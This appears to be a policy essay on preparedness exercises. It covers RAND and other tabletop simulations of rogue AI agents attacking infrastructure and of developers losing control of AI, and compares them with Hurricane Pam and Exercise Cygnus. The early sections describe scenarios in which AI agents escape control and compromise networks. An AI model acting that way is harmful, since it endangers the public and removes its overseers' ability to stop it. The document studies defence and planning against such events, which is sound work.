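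- **Fight back.** All four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.
- **Fall back on other systems.** They wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, in case the agents had damaged the main systems beyond repair.

They also looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

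The participants had no plan to follow, so these exercises were a way to discover what a plan would need rather than to test one. RAND intends to give some later groups ready-made playbooks to criticise, or the ability to identify the attacker quickly, which would come closer to a fit test.

Hugging Face had similar trouble identifying its attacker in July 2026, more than a year after RAND's participants asked for a way to trace agents to their owners.

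### Other AI exercises

CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because it predates agents like those in the July attack by two years.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the institute ran alongside a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors including China. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading developer might have lost control of an AI system. Later reports added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at any intellectual task.

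The teams struggled to decide which reports to believe, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The institute concluded that current crisis response may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Other planners can reuse the scenario, but they can't check this conclusion because the institute's account doesn't record what each team decided.

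Governments have since taken part in more specific exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the model's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so officials no longer had the influence they had had with the first.

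Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on the developer's account.

RAND has run the largest exercise programme described here. According to Girven, a RAND researcher, it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by the time it published its first report in October 2025. Two of its other scenarios provide real lists on which to try the leave-one-out test. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion AGI programme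 and a US company then claims to have reached AGI.

| Exercise left out | Needs that the other three cover | Needs that they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Rapid analysis of AI systems, cooperation with companies and other countries | Shutting down selected machines, counterattack, secure communications, backup systems |
| Viral Uplift | Monitoring who is developing dangerous AI | Surveillance for new diseases |
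| Two Moonshots | Checking technical claims, working with developers | Judging whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead |
| European exercises | Independent evaluation, public messaging, international cooperation | An agreed threshold for a national crisis |

Much as with the payment operator, expertise and contacts carry over from one threat to another, while the means of dealing with a particular threat mostly do not. Surveillance for new diseases was the highest priority in the virus exercises, but a planner who had only the other three lists would have missed it.

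The overlap may partly reflect RAND's methods, since its researchers used the same format for all four sets of exercises and wrote up the results. The published summaries list only the main needs, so a full comparison could reveal more overlap.

### What small groups can show

A single group can reveal a gap in a plan. If 12 experienced officials can't say who has the authority to shut down a data centre, the government has a problem, even if another group could answer.

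Groups are much less reliable for showing that a list of gaps is complete. Only one of RAND's four groups pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks needed to organise the response. If a quarter of all such groups would notice this, the chance that four groups would all miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, and the chance that ten would all miss it is about 6%.

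Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but even if only 47% of such groups would want this, there would be about a 5% chance that all four did. RAND also chose participants for their experience rather than at random, and changed the scenario slightly between runs.

Role-players can't show how likely the scenario is or whether a shutdown would work. They also can't show how an AI system would react, because the organisers decide that. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a different exercise, in which one participant played the rogue AI. A human opponent can exploit weaknesses that a fixed script doesn't cover, but may not behave as a real AI would.

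### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

Two exercises outside AI preceded a real disaster of roughly the kind they had simulated. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana spent five days responding to an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had hired a contractor, IEM, to run the exercise. IEM told the U.S. Senate that the exercise was meant to drive the writing of response plans. EIIP (2005), an online forum for emergency managers, lists participants from 13 parishes, 30 state agencies and 15 federal agencies, who worked mostly on what to do after the storm struck.

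Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) describes the scenario as a slow-moving storm that pushed water over the levees of New Orleans. In it, more than a million people left and at least 500,000 buildings were destroyed. Some accounts put the imaginary death toll at 60,000.

Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. It killed far fewer people than the simulated Hurricane Pam, but it flooded most of the city and the response failed badly. The plans from the exercise were still drafts. FEMA's director said there had been no money for the follow-up, according to an Associated Press report quoted in SourceWatch's *"Hurricane Pam" simulation*.

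Some lessons were missing from the exercise itself. In Pam, water flowed over the levees, but *Hurricane Pam Exercise* notes that the scenario did not include levee failure. In Katrina, the walls of two major drainage canals gave way. A breach requires a different response because water keeps pouring in until engineers close the gap. No agency had a plan for doing that.

Officials knew about other problems and did too little. About 100,000 people in New Orleans were thought to have no way of leaving on their own. The state's transport department had accepted responsibility for arranging evacuation transport, but had done nothing to prepare.

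Louisiana did act on one lesson from real storms. It had practised using both sides of a motorway for outbound traffic since 1998, and it revised the system after a 15-hour traffic jam during Hurricane Ivan in 2004. Before Katrina, 1.3 million people left the areas around New Orleans in about 30 hours, according to American City & County's *Lessons in Disaster*.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

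The UK's Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) records more than 950 participants from 13 UK government departments, the devolved governments, the health services, local emergency groups and six prisons. They responded to the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Ministers attended simulated crisis meetings while staff worked from their usual offices, so the exercise was a fairly realistic test of carrying out plans.

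Public Health England concluded that the command structures were sound, but that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed. Participants also based important decisions, such as how to handle mass burials, on untested assumptions about how the public would react.

Because the exercise began in week seven, participants did not have to try to stop the virus early on. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that no UK exercise before Covid-19 had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. A smaller exercise in February 2016, Alice, had come closer to doing so by simulating an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS, with 50 cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak. They asked for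 a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the exercise's 12 actions to anyone, and did not complete the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine.

| Case | Lesson the exercises missed | Lesson known but not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana before Katrina | The levees might break | Many residents had no transport |
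| UK before Covid-19 | What mass testing and lockdowns would require | The country needed a plan for quarantine |

These failures need different remedies. Planners who keep missing lessons need more varied scenarios, and the leave-one-out test can help them find the gaps. Lessons that nobody acts on need a named official, money and a deadline. *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan that specifies who will do what.

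### Plans that only reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable*, argues that many plans for unprecedented disasters are "fantasy documents". He studied plans for nuclear meltdowns, nuclear attacks and large oil spills, and concluded that they had no chance of succeeding but reassured the public and the organisations themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations learn to respond well through experience, and for these events they have little or none.
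2. They write plans anyway, because regulators and the public want to see that someone is in control.
3. Nobody can show that a plan is unrealistic until the disaster happens, so a bad plan serves this purpose as well as a good one.
4. The plan then makes a dangerous activity look acceptable, and the activity continues or expands.

Clarke cites, for example, the plans for cleaning up oil in Prince William Sound, Alaska, which proved unrealistic when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. In a study of the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York State, Clarke and Perrow argue that organisations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others.

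In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) extends the argument to reports written after disasters, which he says often exist to prove that an authority has done something. The follow-up to Cygnus partly fits this description. The government set up a board to improve pandemic planning, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had found the board's existence reassuring.

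The Cygnus report itself was not a fantasy document, because it described the plans as inadequate. This points to a weakness in the third premise. Nobody can test a whole plan for an unprecedented event in advance, but people can test many of its parts, and a bad plan may fail those tests. For example, an AI developer that promises to shut down its agents within an hour can let outsiders choose the night of a trial shutdown and time how long it takes.

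Clarke's argument is strongest when no drill can check whether a plan would work, as with a plan to contain a system much more capable than any that exists. A regulator should be wary of allowing a developer to build such a system based on that plan.

### Resilience instead of anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different case against detailed planning in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning from them). Anticipation works well for dangers people understand. When they don't understand the dangers, he argued, anticipation spends money on hazards that never occur and leaves less for dealing with the one that does.

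Suppose the payment operator can spend its budget in one of two ways. Preparing for its listed scenarios would save $50 million if the next incident is on the list and nothing if it isn't. General reserves of staff, cash and equipment would save $20 million either way. Preparing for the list is better only if the next incident has more than a 40% chance of being on it.

If some of the specific preparations would still save $15 million in an incident that isn't on the list, the required chance falls from 40% to about 14%. The disagreement with Wildavsky therefore depends partly on how well plans do in transfer tests.

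Learning by trial and error also requires that people survive the errors. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Resilience suits that situation well, but it is little use against an irreversible loss of control, because nobody would be able to apply what they learned.

### What carries over to a different event

Defenders of planning reply to both critics that the relationships and powers people rehearse are useful even when the scenario turns out to be wrong. Several cases support them:

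- During Katrina, some officials used ideas from the unfinished Pam drafts with some success. But Pam was also a hurricane in New Orleans, so the ideas did not have to carry over very far.
- After Cygnus, UK officials drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, so the legal work was useful against a different disease.
- The UK government recruited about 15,000 staff while preparing to leave the European Union without a trade deal. The minister Oliver Dowden told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, and the work had also improved officials' knowledge of supply chains and increased medicine stocks.

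The Brexit preparations are the best evidence that preparing for one emergency can help in a very different one, but this evidence is disputed. The preparations also took staff away from other emergency planning, and the people who praised them were ministers in the government that ran them.

There is less evidence about relationships than about laws and staff. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House research that found people built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic. This suggests that responders need such networks, but it doesn't show how much better they would have done with networks they had already rehearsed.

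All these cases also lack a comparison with similar organisations that had not prepared. Cygnus could provide one, because only eight of the 42 local emergency groups took part. Researchers could compare how those eight and the other 34 handled Covid-19, although the eight may have been better prepared even before the exercise.

Planners for AI incidents could avoid that problem by choosing participants at random. A regulator might select half of a country's payment operators to rehearse their response to an attack by outside agents this year, then give every operator the same surprise drill on a scenario none of them has seen.
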